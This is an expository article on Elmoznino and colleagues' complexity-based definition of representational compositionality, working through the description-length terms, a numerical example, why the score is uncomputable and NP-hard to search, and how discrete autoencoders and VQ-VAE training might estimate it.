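# Finding the smallest discrete description of a continuous representation

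## The shortest description of a representation in discrete parts

Something is compositional if it consists of parts that also appear in other combinations. Human language is the usual example, because someone who knows a few thousand words and some grammar can understand sentences that nobody has said before. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers want to know whether the internal states of brains and artificial neural networks are also compositional. This is hard to determine because a network's internal state is a list of numbers, and nothing in the list marks where one part ends and the next begins.

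One way around this is to use compression, defining the parts as the symbols that give the shortest total description of the numbers. That description includes both the sequences of symbols and the rule that turns them back into numbers. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of this kind. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 as *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*. The symbols aren't given in advance, so measuring compositionality in this sense means searching for them.

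When a network processes an input, such as a photograph, each unit in a given layer produces one number, its activation. A layer with D units therefore produces a vector of D numbers per photograph. Stacking the vectors for N photographs gives a table with N rows and D columns. This table is the *representation*, Z, that is to be compressed. Writing down an arbitrary real number would take infinitely many bits, but a computer stores each activation with a fixed number of digits, so Z is a finite string of bits and has a shortest description.

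### Program length as a measure of information

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. If U is the machine that runs the programs and l(r) is the length of program r, then

$$K(x) = \min_r \{\, l(r) : U(r) = x \,\}.$$

The string that repeats "01" five hundred times has 1,000 binary digits, but a Python line of 15 characters, or 120 bits, produces it: `print("01"*500)`. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses is just as long, but a program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the tosses themselves. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If x is y written backwards, K(x|y) is tiny even when both strings are random.

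Changing the programming language shifts K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because any general-purpose language can simulate any other. Equations between Kolmogorov complexities hold only up to such constants and some small logarithmic terms, as Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, a follow-up to the original definition. The same applies to the equations below.

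If the probabilities of the possible items are known, an item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. A symbol that appears half the time takes 1 bit, one that appears an eighth of the time takes 3 bits, and one of ten equally likely symbols takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Fractional lengths are possible because arithmetic coding encodes a whole sequence as one code, without rounding each item up to a whole number of bits.

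Usually the probabilities need describing as well, and this leads to the *two-part code*: first a model, then the data in the code that the model makes possible. Suppose that 1,000 tosses of a bent coin gave 900 heads. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. Stating that heads has probability 0.9 takes perhaps 10 bits, after which each head costs 0.15 bits and each tail 3.32, or about 469 bits for all the tosses. The total is about 480. For a model m and data x the length is

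$$L_m(x) = K(m) + l_m(x),$$

where $l_m(x)$ is the cost of the data once the model is in place. For the best such model, the first term measures the structure in x and the second the randomness left over. A more detailed model makes the first term longer and the second shorter, and the best two-part code stops where a further refinement would cost more than it saves.

### Language, sentences, semantics and corrections

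Elmoznino and colleagues begin with the textbook definition of compositionality, in which what a complex expression means follows from what its constituents mean and how they are arranged. They object that this definition assumes each meaning has a symbolic expression attached, which raw activations lack. The definition also allows any function from constituents to meanings, including the arbitrary ones behind idioms such as "he kicked the bucket". Their replacement builds on the two-part code and assumes that the shortest program that prints a compositional Z has four components.

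The program first describes each row of Z by a *sentence*, w, a sequence of at most M symbols from a finite *vocabulary* V. If Z holds a network's responses to photographs of scenes, a sentence might list the objects and their relations, but it isn't written in a human language, and a symbol only has to shorten the description. The N sentences together make up W. To encode them in few bits, the program also needs the *language*, p_w, a probability distribution over sentences that lets more probable sentences have shorter codes.

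The next part of the program is the *semantics*, f, a function that maps a sentence w to a predicted vector. Symbols are discrete and activations are nearly continuous, so the prediction is usually inexact, and the program must include *correction bits* to recover the true vector z. For each number in the vector, f outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the correction takes −log₂ N(z; f(w)) bits. It takes few bits when the distribution is narrow and centered near z, and more when the distribution is far from z or very wide. Because Z has finite precision, the calculation uses a discrete approximation of the normal distribution.

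The sum of the four costs is the description length, and the smallest achievable sum is

$$K(Z) = \min_{p_w,\,W,\,f}\; \underbrace{K(p_w)}_{\text{language}} + \underbrace{K(W|p_w)}_{\text{sentences}} + \underbrace{K(f)}_{\text{semantics}} + \underbrace{K(Z|W,f)}_{\text{corrections}}.$$

The second term is the sum of −log₂ p_w(w) over all the sentences, and the fourth is the sum of the correction bits over all the vectors.

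The terms have to be minimized jointly because reducing one can increase another. Adding a symbol to the vocabulary raises K(f), since the semantics must now include what the symbol stands for. The sentences may also take more bits to encode, because the language spreads its probability over more symbols. In return, some predictions become more accurate and need fewer correction bits. The symbol is worth adding only if it saves more correction bits than it adds to the semantics and the sentences.

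This assumes that the shortest program has the four-part form. If a program of another form is shorter, the minimum above overestimates the true Kolmogorov complexity. Elmoznino and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether neural representations share the symbolic structure that many cognitive scientists attribute to conscious thought. They argue that a representation without that structure would be recognizable by its high estimate of K(Z).

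### The compositionality score

The score divides the whole description length by the part of it that remains once the sentences are in hand:

$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z|W)}.$$

The numerator is the four-term sum above, and the denominator keeps only the semantics and the corrections. The score is easier to read after a small rearrangement. Let A be the bits for language and sentences, and B the bits for semantics and corrections. Then

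$$C(Z) = 1 + \frac{A}{B}.$$

So the score C is never below 1 and has no upper limit. It is high when the sentences carry a lot of information and a short rule, with few corrections, turns them into the right vectors. A high K(Z) alone does not guarantee a high score, because if the extra bits are all corrections, they add to B and C falls towards 1. Elmoznino and colleagues connect the ratio with a hypothesis from cognitive science that compositional languages emerge under competing pressures to be expressive and to be simple.

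The language, the sentences and the semantics are not settings for a researcher to choose. They are whatever the minimization returns for this particular Z, and in that sense the parts are intrinsic to the representation. Two people with the same table of activations should in principle arrive at the same parts, whatever they believe about the photographs behind it. Many earlier measures instead take parts from outside, such as captions or the known attributes of a scene, and test how well Z can be rebuilt from them. (The 2024 paper also defines a version of the score for sentences given in advance.)

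This argument has a gap, because minimizing the total length need not fix how that length divides between A and B. If one program has long sentences and a short rule, and another of equal length has short sentences and a long rule, K(Z) is the same for both but C(Z) differs. The definition refers only to "the shortest program" and doesn't say how to break ties. In the 2026 follow-up, Elmoznino and colleagues handle ties more carefully, but for a different quantity. They take the simplest of the models that give the shortest two-part code, and state as an assumption that only one such model exists. The newer quantity doesn't involve sentences and is the number of bits needed to describe the best model of a whole object, given the best models of the pieces into which someone has divided it.

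### Why a table of sentences scores low and concatenation scores high

Suppose a representation's vectors fall into tight clusters, one for each possible sentence, with the cluster centers scattered at random. Knowing the symbols in a sentence does not help to locate its cluster, so the semantics can only be a lookup table with one row per complete sentence, or |V|^M rows in total. With a vocabulary of ten symbols and sentences sixteen symbols long, the table has 10¹⁶ rows. The corrections take few bits, but K(f) is enormous, so B is much larger than A and the score is just above 1.

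If each center is instead a chain of shared pieces, the semantics needs only one short vector per symbol and an instruction to write them side by side. The instruction takes the same few bits however long the sentences are, so K(f) grows with |V| instead of |V|^M, and ten short rows replace 10¹⁶ long ones. Each symbol determines its own part of the vector regardless of its neighbors, which machine-learning researchers call disentanglement. If meanings depend on pairs of symbols, or mostly on single symbols with a little context-sensitivity as in human language, K(f) lies somewhere between the extremes.

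*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) gives a similar count for the sender's map from data to messages. An arbitrary one-to-one encoding has to list a separate message for every item, while a compositional one only needs a short code for each value of the factors that generate the items. With three factors of ten values each, the compositional encoding needs 30 short codes instead of 1,000 full messages.

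Low scores can arise for other reasons. If Z varies smoothly, with no clusters, any finite vocabulary can only approximate it, and the correction bits make B large. If Z is a constant, the rule is trivial and there are no errors, but one single-word sentence describes every row, so A is close to zero. According to Elmoznino and colleagues, semantics score high when they are built from a few reusable modules, which the program defines once and applies many times, or when they have many symmetries. If swapping one symbol for another always shifts the vector by the same amount, one stored vector covers every sentence in which the swap occurs.

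### A worked example

The paper's simplest synthetic representations follow the concatenation recipe. They too are called lookup-table representations, but their table has a row for each symbol, not each sentence. By default there are N = 1,000 sentences of M = 16 symbols, with each symbol chosen uniformly from a vocabulary of ten. The vectors have D = 64 numbers, so each symbol stands for 64/16 = 4 numbers and the table holds 40 in total. The table entries come from a discretized normal distribution with standard deviation 1, on a grid with steps of 0.01. The recipe then adds noise with standard deviation 0.01, or one grid step, to every number in Z.

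The appendix gives a formula for each term but no bit counts. The counts below, and the other figures in the rest of this section that are calculated from the formulas, are not published results.

| Term | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Language | log₂ 10 + log₂ 16 | 7 |
| Sentences | 1,000 × 16 × 3.32 | about 53,150 |
| Semantics | 40 table entries × 8.69 | about 350 |
| Corrections | 64,000 noise values × 2.02 | about 129,500 |

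A is therefore about 53,200 and B about 129,900, which gives C ≈ 1.41. The program takes about 183,000 bits. Coding the 64,000 numbers one by one, with no sentences, would take about 556,000, so the symbols shorten the description by about two thirds even though the score looks modest.

Without the noise, B shrinks to the 350 bits of the table, and C rises to about 154. The symbols, the table and the rule are the same in both cases. The noise is far too small to make one symbol look like another, but it still lowers C by a factor of about a hundred. C therefore depends both on how neatly the parts combine and on how much of Z they leave unexplained, down to the last stored digit. Storing the same noisy numbers on a grid ten times finer would add about 3.3 correction bits to each number and lower C to about 1.15.

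Without noise, C also depends on the number of inputs. Ten times as many sentences make A ten times larger while the table stays the same size, so C rises from 154 to about 1,530. With noise, A and the correction bits grow together, and C stays at 1.41. Comparing the scores of two representations therefore makes little sense unless they have the same number of rows and the same precision.

### The synthetic tests

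Elmoznino and colleagues varied one setting of this recipe at a time, with ten random seeds for each, and checked whether C changed as one would intuitively expect. Longer sentences should increase compositionality because they divide the vector into more parts, and C does rise with sentence length. With the default noise, the formulas give about 1.02 for one-symbol sentences and 2.64 for 64-symbol sentences. Longer vectors with the same sentences should reduce compositionality because each word becomes more complicated while the combinations stay the same, and C does fall, from about 2.6 at 16 numbers per vector to about 1.2 at 160.

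There should be a peak at an intermediate vocabulary size, because A grows only with the logarithm of |V| while the table grows in proportion to |V|. With one symbol nothing can vary, and with a huge vocabulary the variety comes from the number of words instead of from combining them. The paper reports a sharp early rise followed by a steady fall, and finds that longer sentences move the peak to larger vocabularies. The listed settings do not quite reproduce this curve, because with the default noise the peak would come near 675 symbols and the listed range ends at 100. The plotted runs presumably used a wider range or less noise.

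A further test assigned each table row to a chunk of q consecutive symbols instead of a single symbol. Larger chunks mean more context-dependence, as with idioms. The score falls as q grows because the table grows exponentially, from 40 numbers for single symbols to 800 for pairs and 160,000 for chunks of four.

The authors also generated representations from small artificial grammars. Each word has a part of speech and a vector. A parser arranges the sentence as a tree, and at every node a matrix for the relevant grammar rule merges two vectors into one, until a single vector remains at the root. More rules should mean less compositionality, since part of what makes a language impressive is that it expresses so much with few rules. C fell when a level of the grammar had more types of phrase, and also when more levels had their own rules. At the default of ten numbers per vector, each rule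 needs a matrix of 200 numbers, so five rules take as many bits as the vectors for all 100 words. The bits for extra rules add to K(f), and so to B.

The paper compares C with topological similarity, a common heuristic that correlates the distances between sentences with the distances between their vectors. Topological similarity showed the same trend as C for chunk size but the opposite trend for sentence length and vector length. It was highest for a vocabulary of one word and erratic on the grammars. This is decent evidence that C matches intuition better than the heuristic does, but it is weaker than a plot of measurements would normally be, because most of these trends follow from the formulas without any data.

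In all of these tests, Elmoznino and colleagues wrote the programs that generated Z, so they could calculate values of C without a search, by inserting the description lengths of the language, sentences, semantics and noise into the definition. They describe these values as exact, which holds only if the generating program is also the shortest one, as the definition requires. That is plausible at the default settings but false for chunks of four, where the table alone has 160,000 entries. Z contains only 64,000 numbers, so listing it directly is much shorter. The direct listing has no sentences and a score of exactly 1, against 1.03 for the generating program, so the downward trend still holds. For the activations of a trained network, there is no known generating program to use, and Elmoznino and colleagues did not attempt to estimate C(Z) for one.

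## Why exact search is impossible and how a discrete autoencoder replaces it

Scoring a trained network's activations requires searching for the language, the sentences and the semantics, but no algorithm can find the shortest program for every table of numbers. Restricting the program to a simple fixed form makes the search finite, but there are still |V|^(NM) ways to assign sentences to the vectors, far too many to try. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore propose training a neural network to find short descriptions, though it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest ones.

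### No algorithm can compute K(Z)

Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute K(x) for every string x. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The extended program would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K for every string.

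An exact search fails because some programs never stop. Someone could run every program shorter than the best one found so far, a few steps of each in turn, and switch whenever a shorter one prints Z and halts. The length of the best program would eventually reach K(Z), but nobody would know that it had, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print Z and halt. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs halt, and *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) gives this as the reason Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

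C(Z) is "uncomputable", as Elmoznino and colleagues say in their limitations section. They also call it intractable because computing it requires an exponentially large search over languages, sentences and semantics, but this understates the problem, since an exponential search would eventually finish.

Upper bounds on K(Z) are easy to obtain, because any working code for Z, together with its decoder, is a program that prints Z and so can't be shorter than K(Z). *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses this fact to justify minimizing the length of an explicit code instead of K(Z), which is uncomputable. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* measures the complexity of image datasets by their compressed size as PNG files, and several other compressors ranked the datasets in much the same order.

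This isn't enough for compositionality, because a PNG file isn't divided into sentences and semantics and so gives neither A nor B. Even a description with four separate terms bounds only their sum. If a search returns a total that is 10% too long, C may be too high or too low, depending on which terms contain the excess.

### What stays hard when the form of the program is fixed

The four-part form alone does not make the problem computable, since K(p_w) and K(f) are also lengths of shortest programs. One also has to fix how the program encodes its language and semantics. The worked example does this with equally likely symbols and a ten-row lookup table. Each term then has a formula, and the number of candidates is finite. There are 10¹⁶ possible sentences for each vector and 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign sentences to all 1,000 vectors. Renaming the ten symbols does not change the description,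 but discounting these duplicates reduces the count only by a factor of 3.6 million.

The search is hard because it starts with neither the table nor the sentences, not merely because there are many candidates. A computer can sort 1,000 numbers in an instant, even though there are astronomically many ways to order them. In the worked example, each half of the search is easy once the other half is done. Given the table, comparing each of a vector's 16 pieces with the ten rows finds the best sentence in 160 comparisons. Given the sentences, the best row for a symbol is the average of all the pieces that the symbol describes.

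This joint problem turns out to be a familiar one. If the normal distributions all have the same standard deviation σ, and μ(w) is the vector that the semantics predicts from w, then the correction bits for z are

$$-\log_2 \mathcal{N}(z; f(w)) = \text{constant} + \frac{\log_2 e}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert z-\mu(w)\rVert^2.$$

The table and the sentences have the same length for every candidate, so the shortest description is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Cutting the 1,000 vectors into 16 pieces each gives 16,000 points in four dimensions. The task is to place ten centers that minimize the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest center. Apart from the rounding of the table entries, this is the *k-means* clustering problem with k = 10.

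The k-means problem is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved it in time polynomial in the size of the input could be used to solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time, including many for which nobody has found such an algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Aloise, Deshpande and colleagues gave a short proof that k-means is NP-hard in *NP-Hardness of Euclidean Sum-of-Squares Clustering* (2009), replacing an invalid proof from 2004. According to *The Planar k-Means Problem is NP-Hard* (2009), the problem is NP-hard even for points in a plane.

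So even with this simple program form, no efficient method can guarantee the best sentences for every Z, unless P = NP. But this is a worst-case result. In the worked example, two table rows typically lie about 2.8 apart, while the noise moves a piece by only about 0.02, so an ordinary clustering method should find the ten groups from any reasonable start. Exact methods also exist, and Aloise, Hansen and Liberti made one of them considerably faster in *An improved column generation algorithm for minimum sum-of-squares clustering*. It is unclear whether the activations of real networks are closer to the easy cases or the hard ones. The hardness result also doesn't automatically carry over to the full minimization, because a search that can choose its own vocabulary size and semantics need not solve k-means for any particular k.

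### Choosing reusable parts is hard even without noise

Tokenization resembles this problem more closely in another respect, because it describes each item as a sequence of reusable parts. Before a language model reads a text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, such as "token" and "ization". In the *direct* version of the tokenization problem, the vocabulary contains all individual characters plus a limited number of longer pieces, chosen so that a collection of strings can be split into as few pieces as possible.

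*Tokenisation is NP-Complete* (Whittington, Bachmann and Pimentel, 2024) shows that deciding whether a given number of pieces is achievable is among the hardest problems in NP. The proof translates a logic puzzle into strings. The goal of the puzzle is to set true-or-false variables so that as many clauses as possible have at least one of their two conditions met. Many copies of certain strings force the vocabulary to contain, for each variable, either a piece that stands for "true" or one that stands for "false", and the budget doesn't allow both. Each clause becomes a string of five characters, which shrinks to three pieces if the vocabulary contains a piece for either of its conditions. An efficient way to find the best vocabulary would therefore also solve the puzzle efficiently.

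Later papers strengthened the result. Kastreva and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenisation over Bounded Alphabets is Hard*, proved that the problem remains hard with only two distinct characters, and that even getting within a certain constant factor of the best solution is hard. Ion, Mateiu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is Tokenisation?*, considered strings that use only two distinct characters and have a total length of L. They showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a number of pieces within a factor of L^(1−ε) of the best, for any fixed ε above zero. Leaving every string as single characters is always within a factor of L of the best, so this rules out nearly every useful guarantee.

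The problem is easier to approximate if the goal is to maximize the number of pieces a vocabulary saves compared with single characters. For any fixed alphabet, Ion and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes as close as desired to the largest possible saving. But a near-optimal saving can still leave far more pieces than necessary. If the best vocabulary splits a million characters into 1,000 pieces, achieving 99% of the possible saving leaves about 11,000 pieces, eleven times the minimum.

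Tokenization differs from the search for sentences in that its semantics is always concatenation, it has no correction bits, and it counts the pieces but not the bits needed to describe the vocabulary. The results show that choosing reusable parts is hard even when the rule for combining them is trivial and the data contain no noise. They don't show that K(Z) is hard to approximate. In the noisy worked example, listing the 64,000 numbers takes 556,000 bits, about three times as many as the generating program. But that approximation is useless for measuring compositionality because it always gives a score of 1.

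Even the search for a single sentence can be hard. An algorithm can easily split a string into the fewest pieces from a fixed vocabulary, in time that grows with the square of the string's length. But Whittington and colleagues cite a result by Geh and colleagues (2024) that finding the split with the highest probability under a language model is NP-complete. The 160 comparisons in the worked example suffice only because each symbol is independent of its neighbors in both the language and the semantics. If p_w is a language model, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the ones before it, finding the sentence that gives the shortest description may be hard even for one vector with known semantics.

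### The discrete autoencoder and its loss

In an appendix, Elmoznino and colleagues sketch how to replace the search by training a *discrete autoencoder*, a network that encodes a vector into discrete symbols and decodes the symbols back into a vector. The encoder, e, maps a vector z to a sentence e(z), and the decoder is the semantics, f. A third network, the *prior*, is the language, p_w. For the prior, they suggest a Transformer that predicts each symbol from the ones before it, so a sentence's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities.

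Training adjusts all three networks to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[\, \log p_w(w_n) + \log \mathcal{N}\big(z_n;\, f(w_n)\big) \Big],$$

where $w_n = e(z_n)$ is the sentence that the encoder gives to the nth vector.

Each term of the loss is one of the four terms of the description length, and the other two terms are missing:

| Description length | Counterpart in the loss | Networks it trains |
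|---|---|---|
| Sentences, K(W\|p_w) | −log p_w(e(z)), summed over Z | Encoder and prior |
| Corrections, K(Z\|W,f) | −log N(z; f(e(z))), summed over Z | Encoder and decoder |
| Language, K(p_w) | None | None |
| Semantics, K(f) | None | None |

In the worked example, successful training would shorten the description of a single vector from about 609 bits to about 182. At the start, the symbols give the decoder no information about the vector, so its best prediction for every number is a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The corrections then take about 556 bits and the sentence takes 53. Once the encoder chooses the right symbols and the decoder has learned the table, the corrections take about 129 bits and the sentence still takes 53.

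The encoder has to trade the two terms off against each other. It could make the first term zero by giving every vector the same sentence, because the prior would assign that sentence a probability of 1. But the decoder could then no longer distinguish the vectors, and the corrections would stay at 556 bits per vector.

The description length doesn't include the encoder, because a program can print Z from just the finished sentences, the language and the semantics. The prior and the decoder therefore have to be simple, but the encoder can be as large and complicated as the computer allows without affecting C.

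Training software normally computes the loss with natural logarithms, so the loss must be divided by ln 2, or about 0.69, to convert it to bits. The software also often uses the density of the normal distribution, which can exceed 1, in place of the probability of a value on the grid. In the worked example, the density would give the corrections a length of about −4.6 bits per number, which is impossible because a length can't be negative. Adding log₂(1/0.01), or 6.64 bits, per number accounts for the grid and brings the length back to about 2 bits. This constant doesn't affect which sentences are chosen, but the ratio C is meaningless without it.

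The encoder's weights are continuous, so training can improve them by following the gradient of the loss, which takes much less computation than trying out assignments of sentences. But the encoder must choose a discrete symbol, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show how to improve them. The usual solution is to use the entry in a learned list nearest to the encoder's output and substitute an approximate gradient. According to Elmoznino and colleagues, this kind of training is often unstable.

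### What the loss leaves out

The loss doesn't count the bits needed to describe the decoder, so a powerful decoder can lower it by memorizing. Suppose the encoder gives each of the 1,000 vectors an index and the decoder stores them all. Each index takes about 10 bits and the corrections take almost none, so the loss is about 10,000 bits. The program that generated Z has a loss of about 183,000 bits, 18 times as much, so minimizing the loss favors memorizing. But storing the vectors' 64,000 numbers in the decoder takes about 556,000 bits, which makes the full memorizing description about three times as long as the generating one.

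The prior can memorize as well. If it learns which 1,000 sentences occur and gives each a probability of 1/1,000, describing a sentence takes 10 bits instead of 53. This lowers the loss by about 43,000 bits, but storing the list of sentences takes about 53,000 bits. If the loss uses the density of the normal distribution, it has no lower limit, because a decoder that predicts every number exactly can keep shrinking its standard deviation towards zero.

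Elmoznino and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to trust that neural networks trained by gradient descent already tend towards simple solutions. The other is to encourage simplicity with regularization, such as simple architectures, penalties on large weights, modular designs, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and periodically resetting part of the network. In both cases, they would estimate K(p_w) and K(f) after training by prequential coding, which infers a model's complexity from how quickly it learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the description length of a predictive model in the same way.

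Relying on the simplicity of trained networks is risky here. They tend towards simple solutions only to a degree, and a decoder with enough weights and training time can fit 1,000 vectors whether or not they share any parts. Regularization is easier to control but doesn't measure length in bits. Elmoznino and colleagues describe regularized training as equivalent to minimizing K(Z), which would be true only if the penalties equaled the lengths of the prior and the decoder. With a penalty on squared weights, the researcher picks the strength. If it is too weak, the decoder memorizes the vectors, and if it is too strong, the decoder fails to capture real structure, which the corrections then have to encode.

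Measuring the missing terms afterwards would reveal a memorizing decoder only after training had produced it. To get around this, a researcher could train many autoencoders with different architectures and penalties, measure all four terms for each, and keep the one with the smallest total. That would again be a search over descriptions, but over dozens of candidates instead of 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰.

The approach also assumes that neural networks are a good way to write down the shortest language and semantics. Elmoznino and colleagues defend this with evidence that trained networks are far more compressible than their number of weights suggests. The assumption is more plausible for complicated representations than for the worked example, because the example's semantics takes only 350 bits as a table, and a network that has learned the same table might look considerably more complex.

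### One encoder for all vectors

In the definition of K(Z), the minimum is over the sentences themselves, so each vector gets whichever sentence suits it best. The autoencoder only considers sentences that a single network e can produce. For a given prior and decoder, the best sentence for z is

$$w^*(z) = \arg\min_w \; -\log_2 p_w(w) - \log_2 \mathcal{N}(z; f(w)),$$

and e(z) may be a different, more expensive one. The encoder has to learn a general rule for turning vectors into sentences, and training adjusts this rule to do well on average. Unusual vectors, or vectors near the border between two symbols, can end up with poor sentences even if much better ones exist. Researchers who work with variational autoencoders call this loss the amortization gap. Elmoznino and colleagues do not discuss it in their appendix.

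Small errors of this kind can add many bits. Suppose the encoder in the worked example picks the wrong symbol in 1% of cases, or 160 times out of 16,000. Each wrong symbol makes four predicted numbers wrong by about 1.4, which is 140 times the standard deviation of the noise. The decoder can't tell which symbols are wrong, so it has to predict a larger standard deviation everywhere, about 0.14 instead of 0.01. By the formula for the normal distribution, the corrections then take about 5.9 bits per number instead of 2, and their total rises from about 130,000 bits to 376,000. Someone who looked only at the totals would think Z contained a lot of noise that no sentence could describe.

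The remedy is to refine the sentences one vector at a time after training. With the prior and the decoder fixed, the search starts from e(z) and tries replacing each symbol with every other symbol. With 16 positions and ten symbols, that is 144 alternatives per vector. A replacement stays if it reduces the combined length of the sentence and corrections, so the total never rises. In the worked example, one pass would find the best sentence for every vector, because the symbols don't interact. Refitting the decoder to the corrected sentences would then bring the standard deviation back to 0.01.

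When the meaning of a symbol depends on its neighbor, replacing one symbol at a time may not be enough. Suppose the table has a row for each pair of symbols, and both symbols in a pair are wrong. Correcting one selects another unrelated row, which may fit no better, so the search has to change both at once. A sentence of 16 symbols has eight such pairs with 99 alternatives each, which gives a manageable 792 replacements to try. With a neural decoder, nobody knows in advance which symbols interact, so a search could instead keep several promising sentences and extend each one symbol by symbol.

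Refinement adds nothing to the description length, since the program contains only the finished sentences. It also tests the encoder. If refining a random sample of vectors saves many bits, the encoder was missing good sentences. However, refinement doesn't change the decoder, so if the decoder has learned the wrong parts, refinement can only find better sentences made from those parts. Alternating between refining the sentences and refitting the decoder works like the standard algorithm for k-means, which improves at every step and stops at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

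### Training the prior together with the autoencoder or afterwards

The loss trains the encoder, prior and decoder together. With the most popular discrete autoencoder, the VQ-VAE (vector-quantized variational autoencoder), however, researchers usually train the encoder and decoder first and then fit a prior to the trained encoder's sentences. Elmoznino and colleagues cite three successful examples of training all three parts together: *Is the Discrete VAE's Power Stuck in Its Prior?* by Jones and Moore (2020), *End-to-End Text-to-Speech Using Latent Duration Based on VQ-VAE* by Yasuda and colleagues (2021), and *Diffusion Bridges Vector Quantized Variational Autoencoders* by Cohen and colleagues (2022).

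Including a prior in the loss while the encoder trains matters for measuring description length. Without one, every sentence of M symbols effectively has the same description length, M log₂|V| bits, so training does not favor predictable sentences. The encoder will use any distinction between symbols that improves the reconstruction even slightly.

Suppose the autoencoder has 20 symbols for the data in the worked example, which need only ten. The encoder can split each symbol in two according to whether the noise in one of the four numbers was positive or negative. The decoder can then predict that number a little better, which saves less than one correction bit per symbol, but stating which half applies takes a full bit. Over 16,000 symbols, the sentences grow by 16,000 bits and the corrections shrink by only about 10,000, so the total gets longer. C also goes up, because some of the noise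 has moved from the corrections into the sentences. An encoder trained without a prior would still split the symbols this way, and a prior added later can't remove the extra bits, because the sign of the noise is random.

Joint training penalizes the encoder for the extra bit, which would discourage the split. But early on, before the decoder has learned to use the symbols, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make the sentences more predictable. The encoder may then drift towards a few common sentences, to which the prior assigns ever more probability, and lose distinctions before the decoder learns to use them. A compromise is to fit the prior afterwards, then refine the sentences with their code length under the prior included in the loss. This can merge needless distinctions without destabilizing the original training.

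### Has anyone estimated C(Z) this way?

In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, Elmoznino and colleagues claim that representational compositionality "can be readily estimated using standard deep learning tools". But they write in the limitations section that they did not attempt this for C(Z), and in the conclusion that measuring it will require new machine-learning tools. Their estimates on real data are for the other version of the score, in which the sentences are given. They dropped the claim from the abstract of the 2025 conference version.

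Elmoznino and colleagues argue that estimating C(Z) is tractable because training an autoencoder takes a feasible amount of computing time, as does retraining the prior and decoder on datasets of different sizes to measure their complexity. They explicitly assume that the autoencoder trains successfully, which is the difficult part. They also expect the estimate to be sensitive to the architecture, the training settings and the amount of data, and concede that methods restricted to linear semantics may be more stable because they involve fewer choices.

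As of late 2026, there appears to be no published estimate of C(Z) that uses sentences found by search, for a trained network or even for the synthetic tables whose sentences are known. The 2026 follow-up by Elmoznino and colleagues studies a different quantity, which is also uncomputable. The synthetic tables would be the obvious place to start, because an autoencoder that scored 1.41 on the worked example would have found a description at least close to the right one. A score of 1.02 would suggest that it had memorized the vectors.

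## Vector quantization: describing a vector by entries in a learned codebook

A discrete autoencoder has to turn its encoder's continuous output into symbols. The VQ-VAE, introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017), does this by *vector quantization*, which replaces the output with the nearest vector in a learned list called the *codebook*. That vector's position in the list is the symbol, so the vocabulary size, |V|, is the number of entries in the codebook.

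### One training step of a VQ-VAE

Suppose the codebook has three entries, c₁ = (0, 0), c₂ = (1, 1) and c₃ = (2, 0), and the encoder turns a vector z into the output h = (1.4, 0.8). The squared distances from h to the entries are 2.6, 0.2 and 1.0, so c₂ is the nearest entry and the symbol is 2. The decoder then predicts z from (1, 1) instead of (1.4, 0.8).

Training computes the gradient of the loss at the decoder's input. Suppose it is (0.5, −0.2), so the loss would fall if the first number were smaller and the second larger. The lookup passes no useful gradient back to the encoder, so van den Oord and colleagues copy (0.5, −0.2) from the decoder's input to h, as if the lookup weren't there. This is the *straight-through* gradient, which *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes as biased but effective. The copy is more accurate when h is close to its entry. Fang,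 Mou and colleagues show in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) that, for a smooth loss, the squared error in the gradient is at most proportional to the squared distance between h and its entry.

Because the copied gradient bypasses the codebook, the codebook needs a loss of its own. The full loss for one symbol is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(z\,|\,c_k) + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[h]-c_k\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert h-\mathrm{sg}[c_k]\rVert^2,$$

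where $c_k$ is the nearest entry and sg[·] means that training treats the value in brackets as a constant. The first term trains the encoder and the decoder, and the second moves the entry towards the output. The third, the *commitment loss*, moves the output towards the entry. Without it, the encoder's outputs could keep growing while the codebook lagged behind.

In the example, the second term has the gradient 2(c₂ − h) = (−0.8, 0.4). With a learning rate of 0.1, c₂ moves to (1.08, 0.96). Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25, though values from 0.1 to 2 gave them similar results. With β at 0.25, the commitment loss adds (0.2, −0.1) to the copied gradient, for a total of (0.7, −0.3) at h. Training passes this gradient on to the encoder's weights. If h were updated directly with the same learning rate, it would move to (1.33, 0.83), and its distance from the entry would shrink from 0.45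 to 0.28. The other two entries do not change.

The first term of this loss corresponds to the correction bits, which are one part of the description length. The other two terms keep the encoder's outputs close to the codebook entries and don't count any bits. The loss leaves out the bits for the sentences because van den Oord and colleagues fit the prior only after training.

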